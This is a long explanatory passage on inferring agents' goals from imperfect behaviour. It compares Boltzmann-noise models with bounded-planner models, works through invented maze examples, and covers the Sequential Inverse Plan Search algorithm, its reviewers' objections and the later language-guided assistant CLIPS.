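### Confused goals and slips

Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake, so that an agent can go wrong in its goal, its plan or its actions.

Mistakes in the goal are temporary. An agent trying to spell "pear" might start spelling "paer", then notice and correct it. At each step in the model, the agent has the same fixed probability of switching from the correct goal to a scrambled version, or from a scrambled version back to the correct goal. The agent uses its current goal only when it makes a plan, so a brief confusion halfway through a plan may have no effect.

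This is a crude account of spelling mistakes. The scrambled version is a random ordering of the letters, so "paer" is no more likely than "rpea". The agent is also as likely to become confused as to recover, so it eventually spends about half its time confused. With the best-fitting probability of 20% per step, its chance of being confused is close to half after five steps. Alanqary and colleagues chose 20% because it helped the model match what observers inferred, so it isn't an estimate of how often people misspell words. They also point out that the kind of confusion can differ between domains, and a more realistic model of spelling could replace the random ordering.

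Mistakes in the plan still come from limited search. The best-fitting budgets were smaller than in the original experiments. In both puzzles, r was 2 and q was 0.9, which gives an average budget of 18 states.

Mistakes in action are slips, such as dropping a block in the wrong place or walking one step too far. The agent usually follows its plan, but with a small probability (5% in the best-fitting settings for both puzzles) it takes one of the other available actions, each equally likely. A slip is therefore as likely to waste a key as to waste a step, if both are possible, whereas a Boltzmann agent is less likely to make the worse mistake.

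Slips also make the second half of the plan check necessary. In the original deterministic puzzles, the agent always did what it had planned and the world responded as expected, so it never reached an unexpected state. An agent that slips can end up on a square that isn't in its plan, and then has to replan from there. Usually it steps back, so a quick correction suggests a slip, as in the example of the forgotten keys.

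*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which is about robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations, divides mistakes differently. It allows for limited rationality both in the demonstrator's choice of steps and in the movements that carry them out. Someone laying a table, for example, could fetch things in an inefficient order or take an awkward path with each plate.

### Searching a little, then choosing with noise

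Later versions of the model combine limited search with the Boltzmann formula. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) was a first step towards this. In its version of the maze, a human and a robot work together to get a gem, and the human can give instructions such as "Can you pass me the blue key?" The observer treats the pair as a single agent that follows the Boltzmann formula. The value of each action is minus the cost of the best plan that starts with it.

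The observer searches for these plans only from the states that the pair actually reaches, and reuses the results of earlier searches, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze in advance. This lets the observer simulate a Boltzmann agent with little computation, but it doesn't limit the agent's foresight, because the agent in the model still knows the cost of every option.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, replaced the exact costs with estimates that the agent improves as it goes. The agent starts with rough estimates, usually from a heuristic. At each step it searches the area around its current state and uses what it finds to correct them. It then chooses an action by this rule:

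P(action | state) ∝ exp(−β × estimated cost of reaching the goal after starting with that action)

The agent keeps the corrected estimates for its next search. This kind of planning is called real-time heuristic search. The observer can also start with a range of possible values for β and infer it along with the goal.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the search an explicit budget and makes it deterministic, so only the agent's choice of action is random. The paper uses the model to infer which word someone is spelling with blocks, from 145 to 807 possible words depending on the blocks. Simulating the agent for every goal takes computation at most proportional to the product of the number of goals, the search budget and the number of steps. This makes the model practical for long lists of goals, though hundreds of words are a lot for a person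 to keep in mind.

Keeping the estimates prevents a loop that can occur in the original agent, which starts every search from scratch. Suppose that agent is in the short corridor and draws a budget of four every time. It walks to the door, and its next search takes it back to the starting square. From there, its search is the same as the first one, so it walks to the door again and repeats the loop for ever. In practice, it eventually draws a larger budget, which breaks the loop, but most people would avoid the loop by remembering that the door was locked.

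The later agent learns from its searches. The square in front of the door at first seems three steps from the gem. But its only exit leads back to a square that seems four steps away, so the true distance must be at least five, and the agent stores that higher figure. More searches raise the estimates further, until heading for the door looks worse than going left.

In this combined model, the search budget and β can vary separately. With a large enough budget, the estimates become exact and the agent is an ordinary Boltzmann agent. With a small budget and a very high β, the agent always takes the action its search ranks highest, so all its mistakes come from the search. Most settings allow both kinds of error. An observer doesn't have to choose one model family in advance, but may find it hard to tell from a wrong step whether the agent searched too little or chose carelessly.

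The combined agent chooses each action separately rather than committing to a plan as the original does. Its mistakes can still come in runs, because a wrong estimate can last for several steps. Suppose that the wrong direction looks two steps shorter than the right one. With a β of 1, the agent goes the wrong way 88% of the time, and the probability that it does so five times in a row is about 53%. For the ordinary Boltzmann agent, that probability was about 1 in 40,000.

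### Objections to the model's assumptions

The original paper, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes reviews of the papers it accepts. Three of the paper's four reviewers had doubts about its model of bounded rationality, separate from a complaint that the tests were circular.

One reviewer asked for a reason to think that planning produces a negative binomial search budget, beyond the distribution's convenient shape. Describing the agent as repeatedly considering giving up provides a reason, but not evidence that people plan this way. It also makes the decision to stop independent of how the search is going. A person would presumably think for longer when a mistake would be serious, and stop sooner after finding an obviously good plan. The original agent does neither, except that it stops if its search reaches the goal. *Infinite Ends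 from Finite Samples* uses a fixed limit instead, which is simpler but no better supported as a description of people.

The same reviewer objected that the randomised A* search might loop for ever and that established versions of A* already existed for agents with limited resources. This agent can't search for ever, because its budget always runs out. Even without a budget, every state on the list has some chance of being picked next, so a search that doesn't keep re-examining old states would eventually cover any finite maze. The randomness is also meant to reflect that people may not rank their options perfectly.

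It is harder to say whether people search like this. The framework accepts any planner that returns a partial plan, so A* isn't essential to it. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later compared two search methods in the block puzzle, A* matched human observers slightly less well than breadth-first search, which examines nearby states first and uses no heuristic. They suggest that people may not represent the details of one another's searches when there are many possible goals. If so, the exact form of the search matters less for imitating observers, but the comparison doesn't show how agents themselves plan.

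Another reviewer pointed out that the agent has a perfect model of its world. It knows where every wall, key and door is, and what every action will do. Replanning after a surprise does let an agent cope with some errors in its model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, but their agent never has such errors because it plans with the real map. It can overlook a locked door because its search stopped too early, but it can't believe that the door is open. An observer could easily confuse these two mistakes, since either would send the agent to the door without a key.

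Later work has started to fill this gap. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the Boltzmann rule with estimated plan costs, but calculates them from the state the agent believes it is in. An observer can then infer the agent's beliefs along with its goal. But the observer must also consider many more explanations, because a detour could come from a false belief, a short search or a careless choice.

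Two reviewers questioned how well the approach would work in worlds where actions have uncertain results. The five-part model allows for random outcomes, but the experiments didn't include any, and A* searches for a plan as if each action had only one result. One of the reviewers suggested a simple extension in which the agent plans as if outcomes were certain. For example, it could assume the most likely result of each action and replan if something else happened.

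Planning only for the most likely result would work well when surprises are rare and harmless, but badly when they are dangerous, because an agent that plans this way has no reason to keep away from a cliff edge. An observer using this model could mistake a sensible precaution for a detour, or for a sign that the agent wanted to go somewhere else.

A reviewer also argued that good decisions don't always require explicit planning. An agent that has learned accurate values can act optimally while looking only one step ahead, so a small search budget doesn't necessarily lead to poor behaviour. This is a serious problem for the original agent, which doesn't learn from experience. The combined agent handles it better because it can start with accurate estimates and then needs little search. It could model a commuter on a familiar route this way, and a tourist with rougher initial estimates.

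Finally, the original planner has unlimited memory and keeps every state it might examine next. One reviewer asked about an agent that could hold only a few. According to *More Than Irrational* (2025), earlier models of imperfect decision-making, including the one by Alanqary and colleagues, lacked a general account of memory.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) includes one kind of memory limit. Its agent incurs a penalty to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then chooses a path through the tree. The agent remembers only the last few rewards it uncovered, plans a limited number of steps ahead, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. It can forget something it has already seen, which the original planner can't do during a search. But it forgets facts about the world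 rather than plans it was considering, so this model doesn't quite answer the reviewer's question.

The area chair recommended accepting the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, provided it acknowledged the risk of assuming the wrong planner. The published version tests several cases where the assumed planner differs from the agent's actual one. It lists worlds with random outcomes as a limitation, but not the assumption that the agent knows the maze perfectly.

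## A failed attempt and a detour, calculated under both models

The three mazes in this section are invented examples, small enough to work through by hand. In each one, the observer sees every move and starts by considering the two possible goals equally probable.

### One key and two doors

An agent with one key stands between two locked doors, A and C. Door A leads to another locked door, B, and the red gem is behind B. Two more keys are behind C. The yellow gem is in the open, four steps away.

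An agent that wants the red gem should start with C. It unlocks C, steps in, picks up both keys, steps back, unlocks A, steps through, unlocks B and takes the gem, which makes eight actions. If it unlocks A first, it has no key for B and no way to get one.

| First action | Total actions if the goal is red | Total actions if the goal is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock A | Impossible | 5 |
| Unlock C | 8 | 5 |
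| Step towards yellow | 10 | 4 |

The agent unlocks A. Suppose first that the observer uses the Boltzmann model, with a cost of 1 per action and a β of 1. For an agent that wants yellow:

P(unlock A | yellow) = exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−4) + exp(−5) + exp(−5)) = 0.21

If an agent that wants red unlocks A, it accumulates negative reward forever without reaching the gem. Unlocking A therefore has a value of minus infinity, so its probability is 0 for any nonzero β. The posterior for red is then also 0, and nothing the agent does later can raise it.

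An infinite cost is a strong assumption. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) distinguishes problems where it makes sense, such as climbing Everest, from those where failure has a finite penalty. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions.) Someone who might miss a concert would lose only the price of the ticket, so they wouldn't hire a private jet to get there. In the finite version, the agent can give up for a fixed penalty, and does so whenever reaching the goal would cost at least that much.

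With a penalty of 10, the posterior for red is 17%. With a penalty of 20, it is about 1 in 100,000, but lowering β to 0.125, the value that Alanqary and colleagues found best for their maze, raises it to 24%. So the observer can get almost any answer below 50% by changing the penalty and β. It can't get an answer above 50%, because that would take a penalty below 8, and then an agent that wanted red would give up at once.

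The observer could also use a different reward. In the Boltzmann model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison, the agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9. This is known as discounting. A gem eight steps away is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and an unreachable gem is worth 0. With a β of 1:

P(unlock A | red) = exp(0) ÷ (exp(0) + exp(0.43) + exp(0.35)) = 0.25

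P(unlock A | yellow) = exp(0.59) ÷ (exp(0.66) + exp(0.59) + exp(0.59)) = 0.33

The posterior for red is now 44% instead of 0, with the same maze, the same action and the same β.

However, red remains plausible mainly because this agent is close to random. The rewards are so small that an agent that wants red unlocks C, the right door, only 39% of the time, compared with 88% with step costs. Raising β to 5 reduces the posterior for red to 18%. At a β of about 15, a wasted step affects the choices of an agent that wants yellow as much as it did with step costs, and the posterior for red falls to 0.5%. The form of the reward determines whether the observer rules red out completely, but the noise accounts for most of the difference between 0 and 44%.

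With discounting too, unlocking A counts against red for every β above 0. The one exception involves the problem of near-copies that Bobu and colleagues raised. Doors A and C are equally useless to an agent that wants yellow, but the formula counts them as two separate wrong choices. If the observer treats them as one option and splits its probability between the doors, P(unlock A | yellow) falls to 0.24, and the posterior for red rises to 51%. With this change, the posterior for red is at most 57% at any β.

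### The same failure from a short search

Suppose the observer assumes a bounded planner whose search misses door B half the time. If the planner wants red and misses B, it plans to unlock A. If it notices B, it plans to unlock C. It also slips 5% of the time, as in the model of Alanqary and colleagues, and is then equally likely to take either of the other two actions.

P(unlock A | red) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.49

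P(unlock A | yellow) = 0.025

The posterior for red is 95%. The 0.5 is a guess, so it is worth changing:

| Chance of missing door B | P(unlock A), red | P(unlock A), yellow | Posterior for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.025 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.025 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.025 | 82% |
| 1% | 0.034 | 0.025 | 58% |
| 0% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 50% |

Unlocking A is evidence for red as long as the agent has any chance of missing B. The strength of that evidence also depends on the slip rate. If the agent slips 20% of the time, the posterior in the 50% row falls from 95% to 82%.

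The bottom row is surprising because the failure is no evidence at all against red, even though the agent in that row never misses the second door. This is because the chance of a slip doesn't depend on its consequences. That assumption alone raises the probability of red from 0 to 50%, and limited search accounts for the rest of the increase.

The later model that combines limited search with Boltzmann noise drops the assumption about slips. An agent that misses B thinks the red gem is three actions away through A. With step costs and a β of 1, the value Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted to people's guesses in their block-spelling task, this agent unlocks A 87% of the time. If half of agents miss B, the posterior for red is 67%, so the observer still favours red but with much less confidence.

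If the agent next steps through A and stops in front of B, the observer that assumes slips and limited search becomes 99.7% sure of red. The Boltzmann observer with discounting goes from 44% to only 45%. Under its model, every action is worth 0 to an agent that can no longer reach its gem, so such an agent would move at random. In one of the published mazes, the Boltzmann posterior stopped changing once all the gems had become unreachable.

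### Five steps the wrong way

In the second maze, nothing is irreversible. An agent stands in a long corridor that forks five squares to its right. A locked door blocks one branch, with the red gem behind it, and the yellow gem sits in the open at the end of the other. The only key is eight squares to the agent's left. The agent walks five steps right to the fork, turns round and walks back.

An agent that wants red should have gone left for the key. Each step right adds two actions to its route, so with a step cost of 1 and a β of 1, the probability that a Boltzmann agent takes all five steps is again 0.119⁵, or about 0.00002.

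For the bounded planner, assume that the first search misses the need for a key half the time, that the next search, at the door, finds it, and that the agent slips on 5% of its steps. The probability that the agent makes the bad plan and follows it five steps to the right without a slip is then 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or 0.39. A few agents start with a good plan, slip, and then replan badly, which brings the total to 0.40. An agent that wants yellow walks five steps to the right with probability 0.77.

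| Steps seen so far | Posterior for red, Boltzmann | Posterior for red, bounded planner |
|---|---|---|
| Five right | 0.005% | 34% |
| One step back | 0.03% | 91% |
| Two steps back | 0.2% | 99% |
| Five steps back | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| Six steps back | 88% | Over 99.9% |

For the Boltzmann observer, each step back cancels the evidence from one step forward, so the posterior returns to its initial 50% when the agent is back where it started. Most people, however, would think they had learned quite a lot about someone's goal from watching them walk up to a locked door and turn round.

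This cancelling happens at every β. With a β of 0.125, the posterior for red falls only to 22% at the fork, which looks more sensible, but it returns to 50% when the agent gets back to the start and is 56% one step later. An observer that expects so much noise learns little from any single step, even an informative one.

The bounded planner's advantage also remains when the guessed probabilities change. If the first search overlooks the key 10% of the time, the posterior for red is about 10% at the fork, 67% after one step back and 97% after two. If instead both the first search and the search at the door have an even chance of finding the key, the posterior after one step back is 84% rather than 91%.

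### Why a long mistake can be probable

The Boltzmann model would still fail here if it did not treat the five steps as independent. Suppose the agent chooses between two plans, fetching the key at once or walking to the door first, and follows its choice to the end. The second plan wastes ten actions, so with a β of 1 the agent chooses it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(10)), or about 0.00005. That is only about twice the probability of five separate errors.

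So the error must persist, and the agent must also not know how many actions the plan will waste. A bounded planner that overlooks the door doesn't know it is about to waste ten actions, so the length of the detour doesn't make the bad plan less likely. If the fork were ten squares away, the probability of walking there would fall to about 1 in 1.7 billion under the Boltzmann model. Under the bounded-planner model, the bad plan would still have a probability of 0.5, or more if the longer corridor made the key harder to find.

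Laidlaw and Dragan's policy version of the Boltzmann model would give this detour about the same probability as the ordinary model does, because it still assigns lower probability to worse errors.

A long mistake can also be probable if the agent isn't considering the better plan. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as using the Boltzmann formula to choose among single actions and a few familiar routines. For example, a taxi driver who knows the way to work very well might reach a nearby address by driving to work first. Once the driver has started the routine, the remaining steps need no further choices, so the observer doesn't count each one as a new error.

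They tested this on a simulated driver in a five-by-five grid, where the observer had to infer which squares the driver liked to pass through. An ordinary Boltzmann observer gave the true answer a lower and lower probability as it saw more trips. In a harder version, where the observer didn't know the driver's routines, the new model gave the true answer a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for the ordinary one. The new model had an advantage because the driver did use routines. Modelling routines also raised accuracy from 62% to 66% in guessing which Wikipedia page people were trying to reach, based on records of their clicks from page to page.

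More data doesn't help an observer with the wrong account of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows this for errors caused by temptation rather than limited search. Its simulated diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. An observer that allows for giving in to temptation assigns a 59% probability to the diner preferring the café, while one that allows only for random noise infers a preference for doughnuts.

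### One stray step

The third maze, a corridor with no doors, favours the Boltzmann model. There is a blue gem at the left end and a yellow gem at the right end, each eight squares from the agent. The agent steps left once, then turns and walks right.

| Steps seen so far | Posterior for yellow, Boltzmann (β = 1) | Bounded planner, no slips | Bounded planner, 5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 12% | 0% | 5% |
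| Right | 50% | None | 50% |
| Right | 88% | None | 95% |
| Right | 98% | None | 99.7% |

A planner that never slips has no reason to step left if its goal is the yellow gem, since even a very short search shows that the gem is to the right. The first step therefore rules out yellow and the second rules out blue, so no goal is left to explain the agent's path. In the original model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, search noise could in principle send the agent left, but at their settings this would happen less than once in 100 million searches.

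Adding slips fixes the problem. For any slip rate above zero and below one half, the posterior returns to 50% after the second step and favours yellow after the third. The same is true of the Boltzmann model for any β above 0.

If a planner can also slip, a wrong turn could come from a bad plan or a slip, and the length of the detour helps to distinguish them, as in the example of the forgotten keys. Suppose that one agent in ten starts with a bad plan, which is equally likely to last any number of steps from one to ten, and that the others slip 5% of the time. The probability of a bad plan that lasts exactly one step is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and that of a single slip is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the agent turns back after one step, the probability that it slipped is therefore about 80%.

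Two wrong steps would take two slips, which have a probability of only 0.002, while a bad plan of two steps is as likely as a bad plan of one. The probability of a bad plan is therefore about 80% after two wrong steps and 99% after three. If agents slipped 20% of the time, a bad plan would not become the better explanation until the third wrong step.

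## Inferring plans and goals together with Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The calculations in the last section assumed a known probability that an agent's search misses a door or a key. In a full-sized maze, that probability depends on the random search budget and on the order in which the search examines states, so an observer has to run the planner to find it.

The exact posterior would be:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × the sum, over every possible history, of P(history | goal) × P(observations | history)

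A history is everything hidden from the observer: each plan the agent made, each action it took, and each state it was actually in, since the observer's records are slightly unreliable. The number of possible histories multiplies each time the agent plans again. If each search could end in ten different partial plans, an agent that planned five times could have followed any of 100,000 sequences of plans towards each goal, and the observer would have to run the planner to find them all.

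Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore estimate the sum from a sample of histories. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden by keeping a limited number of guesses and updating them as evidence arrives.

### How the algorithm works

Each hypothesis in SIPS consists of a goal, a partial plan and a simulated agent that follows the plan. It also has a weight, which measures how well it has matched the real agent so far. The program estimates the posterior probability of a goal by adding up the weights of the hypotheses with that goal and dividing by the total weight of all hypotheses.

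In the forked corridor from the last section, both gems are to the agent's right, but the key to the red gem's door is to the left. Suppose the program starts with 20 equally weighted hypotheses, ten for each gem, and half of all searches for the red gem miss the need for a key.

No hypothesis has a plan yet, so the program runs the bounded planner once for each, drawing a new search budget every time. All ten yellow hypotheses get plans to walk right. By chance, the search misses the key for only four of the red hypotheses, and these also get plans to walk right. The other six get plans to go left.

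The real agent steps right. The program moves each simulated agent one step along its plan, then multiplies that agent's weight by the probability of the observer's record given the agent's new position. The records are accurate enough that being one square off reduces an agent's weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to an agent in the right place. The six agents that went left are two squares off, which reduces their weights by a factor of nearly 100 trillion. This leaves four red hypotheses and ten yellow ones, so the posterior probability of red is 4/14, or 29%. The exact answer is 33%, and the program would usually get closer to it with more hypotheses.

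For the next four steps, the program does no planning, because the surviving plans already cover them. It runs the planner for a hypothesis only when the simulated agent would replan. SIPS therefore plans only as far ahead as the agent might have, which takes much less computation than solving the whole maze for every gem in advance.

At the fork, the four red plans end at the locked door, and the program plans again for each of them. Suppose all four new searches find the key. When the real agent turns round, these four simulated agents turn round too, while the yellow ones walk on. After the real agent takes one step back, the red simulated agents have almost all the weight.

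Sixteen of the 20 hypotheses are now useless, so the program *resamples*. It draws 20 new hypotheses from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Here, this produces copies of the other four hypotheses. The copies can diverge later because each new search has its own budget. The program resamples whenever the effective sample size, roughly the number of hypotheses with a substantial share of the weight, falls below a quarter of the number of hypotheses.

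With so few hypotheses, the program can lose the true goal by bad luck. If only one search in ten missed the key, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten red hypotheses walked right. One step by the real agent would then all but eliminate red, and walking back for the key later would not restore it. To deal with this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added *rejuvenation*. After resampling, the program proposes one of two changes to each hypothesis:

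- It may pick a new goal, preferring goals that the heuristic puts close to the agent's present position, and simulate a new history from the start. If the agent is standing at the locked door, the program will often propose the red gem.
- Otherwise, it keeps the goal and replans from around the moment when the simulated agent parted from the real one. A red hypothesis that went left would get another search at the starting square, and this one might be short enough to send it right.

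The program accepts or rejects each change using a standard rule, Metropolis–Hastings. The rule favours changes that fit the records better and corrects for how likely the program was to propose them. Without the correction, nearby goals would gain probability just because the program proposes them often. A new goal also needs a whole new history that fits the records, so the program will probably reject a change of goal after a long or unusual route.

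The supplement to the paper describes rejuvenation as necessary for handling failed and highly suboptimal plans, but slow and hard to tune. The main accuracy tests left it out and used ten hypotheses per goal. The paper's examples of failed plans used rejuvenation and 30 hypotheses per goal, so the accuracy figures and the examples come from different versions of the algorithm.

### Accuracy against three other observers

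Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four simulated worlds: Doors, Keys and Gems; the block-spelling puzzle (Block Words); a grid where a taxi has to deliver a passenger; and a computer network where an attacker has one of 20 goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten servers. For each world, they generated optimal plans with A* and imperfect ones with their own bounded planner.

Two of the three rival observers used the Boltzmann model with discounted rewards and a β of 1. They estimated action values by value iteration, which starts with rough values and repeatedly updates them from those of neighbouring states until they stop changing. The ordinary version updated 250,000 randomly chosen states. The "oracle" version updated only states that appeared in the test routes, which an observer couldn't know in advance. The third observer, a variant of plan recognition, found the best way to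 each goal from the agent's current position at every step and penalised goals exponentially for the extra cost of the whole route.

This table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of an imperfect route:

| World | Goals | States | SIPS | Ordinary Boltzmann | Oracle Boltzmann | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
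| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | About 100,000 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block Words | 5 | About 100,000 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Network attacks | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's main text compares SIPS mostly with the ordinary Boltzmann observer, which scores 33% in the maze and 5% in the network, exactly what guessing would give. In these larger worlds the only reward is at the goal, and 250,000 random updates were too few for information about it to spread back to the agent's position. The values therefore stayed flat, and so did the posterior. This is a disadvantage for anyone using the method, but it is almost no evidence about whether agents make Boltzmann errors. In the taxi world, where the values did converge, the ordinary Boltzmann observer was behind SIPS earlier in the route but well ahead of it late in the route.

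The oracle version is a fairer test of the noise assumption because its values are good enough to reach every goal. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pooled the optimal and imperfect routes, the oracle version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four worlds by the three-quarter mark. SIPS did better early in the maze, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the route, compared with 44% for the oracle version. In the network, the oracle version led throughout.

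SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability, even where the two observers ranked it first about equally often. Late in the Block Words routes, for example, SIPS gave the true word a probability of 90% on average, while the oracle version gave it 45%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the model, since a few steps can be strong evidence for a particular plan. But the setting of β must also contribute, because an agent with that β moves almost at random when the rewards are this small.

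SIPS was also sometimes confident in the wrong goal. On imperfect routes in the network, the probability it assigned to the true goal averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. A spread that large is possible only if nearly all the individual values were close to 0 or 100%. So SIPS was practically certain in nearly every case, and wrong in about one in five. This would happen if the true goal sometimes dropped out of the sample early and, without rejuvenation, never came back.

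On imperfect routes, plan recognition had the highest score, or tied for it, in ten of twelve comparisons (four worlds at three points along the route). This is surprising because those routes came from the same bounded planner that SIPS assumes, with the same settings, so its model of the agents was correct. No method can, on average, pick the true goal more often than an observer that knows exactly how an agent behaves and calculates the posterior exactly. SIPS therefore most likely did worse because it approximated the posterior too roughly with ten hypotheses per goal.

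The advantage of SIPS over plan recognition is speed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that plan recognition took up to 30 times as much computation per step as SIPS. The gap was largest in the network, where plan recognition had to find 20 optimal plans every time the agent moved. Averaged over a whole route, including the initial planning, plan recognition took about 12 times as long as SIPS in the network and less than four times as long in the maze. Comparisons with the Boltzmann observers are less precise because those observers ran on a faster computer but in a slower programming language. Still, the ordinary Boltzmann observer needed nearly an hour of preparation in the maze, compared with about three seconds for SIPS.

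### Detours and dead ends

Most of the four worlds don't allow irreversible failures, so the accuracy figures mostly leave out the situation SIPS was designed for. The supplement illustrates this situation with four routes through the maze, two with detours and two that end in failure.

In one of the detours, an agent that wants the blue gem takes one key, ignores a second, opens a door and then has to go back for the key it ignored. SIPS gives the yellow gem a higher probability until the agent turns back, then switches to blue. Plan recognition gives yellow too high a probability and is slow to correct it, because any route to blue that includes the detour is much longer than the best one.

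Over the first nine steps, the oracle Boltzmann observer assigns more and more probability to the red gem, even though the agent's steps are just as good for reaching the other gems. Discounting shrinks the value of a distant gem, so the model predicts that an agent that wants one will move more randomly. Purposeful steps therefore count as evidence for red, the nearest gem.

In one of the failures, the agent walks past two keys it needs and spends its only key on the first of the blue gem's doors. SIPS settles on blue two steps before the agent uses the key and does not change its answer, while the Boltzmann observer continues to rank red first. Plan recognition had ruled out red, but after the failure it gives all three gems the same probability. In the other failure, plan recognition chooses yellow because that is the only gem the agent can still reach.

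These examples show that SIPS can do something the other observers can't. It is less clear how often it succeeds, because the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for routes that end in failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed these routes to show backtracking and failure, and used a different heuristic for one of the failed routes than for the other three. One of the paper's reviewers didn't find such hand-made cases convincing.

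### The charge of circular testing

Another reviewer raised the more basic objection that, in the submitted version, SIPS always assumed the same planner that had generated the imperfect routes. The reviewer compared this to generating data from a mixture of bell curves, fitting a mixture of bell curves to it, and concluding that such mixtures are exactly what data analysis needs. The reviewer suggested a better test, which was to generate routes with one kind of search and infer goals by assuming another. Two other reviewers asked what would happen if the observer assumed the wrong planner, and one wanted to see the system predict the goals of real people.

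Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded with new experiments, and the reviewer who had called the tests circular raised the paper's score slightly. In the published version, SIPS always assumes the same planner, but the routes come from different agents. These are the percentages of routes for which it ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark:

| Agents that produced the routes | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
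|---|---|---|
| Bounded planners, as SIPS assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Bounded planners with an average budget of 8 states instead of 38 | 53% | 70% |
| Boltzmann agents | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal agents | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the supplement's several results for agents that matched the assumptions exactly range from 73% to 83% in the maze and from 77% to 87% in Block Words.

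The drop for impatient agents in the maze is larger than that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of it to these agents behaving more randomly, which makes their goals harder to infer. But when SIPS assumed the right budget for them, it was correct 73% of the time, the same as for the more patient agents, so the wrong assumption about budget seems to account for the whole drop here.

The heuristic matters even more. In Block Words, SIPS normally assumes that agents estimate how much work each part of the word will take. Some agents instead used a cruder heuristic that only counts the missing parts. SIPS was right about these agents 43% of the time, and 37% when it assumed the crude heuristic, so their behaviour was hard to interpret under either assumption. When agents used the better heuristic, SIPS was right 77% of the time if it assumed that heuristic, but only 33% if it assumed the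 crude one. In the maze, SIPS assumed a heuristic that ignores walls, but it inferred goals at least as well when agents used a better one that took walls into account.

The Boltzmann agents had a β of 50, so they acted much less randomly than the Boltzmann observers assumed. In Block Words, SIPS inferred their goals nearly as well as those of agents using its own planner, but it did clearly worse in the maze.

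The human routes are the most relevant, though they come from only five people at MIT, who each solved 15 mazes and 15 block puzzles. SIPS did about as well on their maze routes as on optimal ones, possibly because the people planned well. A reviewer asked whether they had made mistakes or backtracked, or had more or less found the best solutions. The published description of the study doesn't include an answer. According to that description, participants could give up when a goal had become unreachable, and the program recorded their actions once they reached the goal, so the data may not include failures.

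These experiments only partly address the charge of circularity. They show that SIPS still works fairly well when its model of the agent is somewhat wrong. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't run the Boltzmann or plan-recognition observers on the same routes, so the results don't show whether SIPS was better than those observers at finding people's true goals. They also didn't try the reviewer's suggestion of replacing A* with a different search method for the agents.

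### Adding instructions and assistance

SIPS infers goals only from a person's actions. A later system by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), also uses what the person says, and then helps them. It relies on the combined model of limited search and Boltzmann choice described earlier, with β as one of the unknowns. Because there are few enough goals to check every one, CLIPS doesn't use a random sample of hypotheses, which could lose the true goal by chance.

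CLIPS assumes that the human plans for both partners, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps. A language model estimates how likely the human's words are given each set of steps they might mean. If the human asks for "a red key" when there are three, CLIPS can infer which one they mean from where they are heading. If they ask for one red key but need two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetches both.

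CLIPS updates its beliefs only on what the human does and says. The human's plan includes actions for the assistant, so an assistant might also treat its own behaviour as evidence about that plan. If it had been standing still, it would then wrongly conclude that the human wanted something that required no help. To decide how to help, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all goals that are still plausible. In one maze, the human asks for a red door to be unlocked, and CLIPS chooses the red door that leads to both of the likely gems.

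On 30 maze problems with four possible gems, CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 74%. It gave 55% from the instructions alone and 31% from the actions alone, which is barely better than guessing. Human participants averaged 67%. GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that accepts images and is far less capable than current models, gave 29%. In a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible tasks, CLIPS gave the true task 63%, compared with 37% from instructions alone and 25% from actions alone.

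These results make a good case for combining words and actions, but they don't help to choose between models of error, because all three versions used the same planner. The researchers also wrote the problems so that the actions or the instructions would often be ambiguous, and the human partner in the assistance tests was simulated.

### Proposing goals instead of listing them

All the observers described so far need a list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues removed this requirement for the block-spelling task, where the goal could be any English word the blocks could spell.

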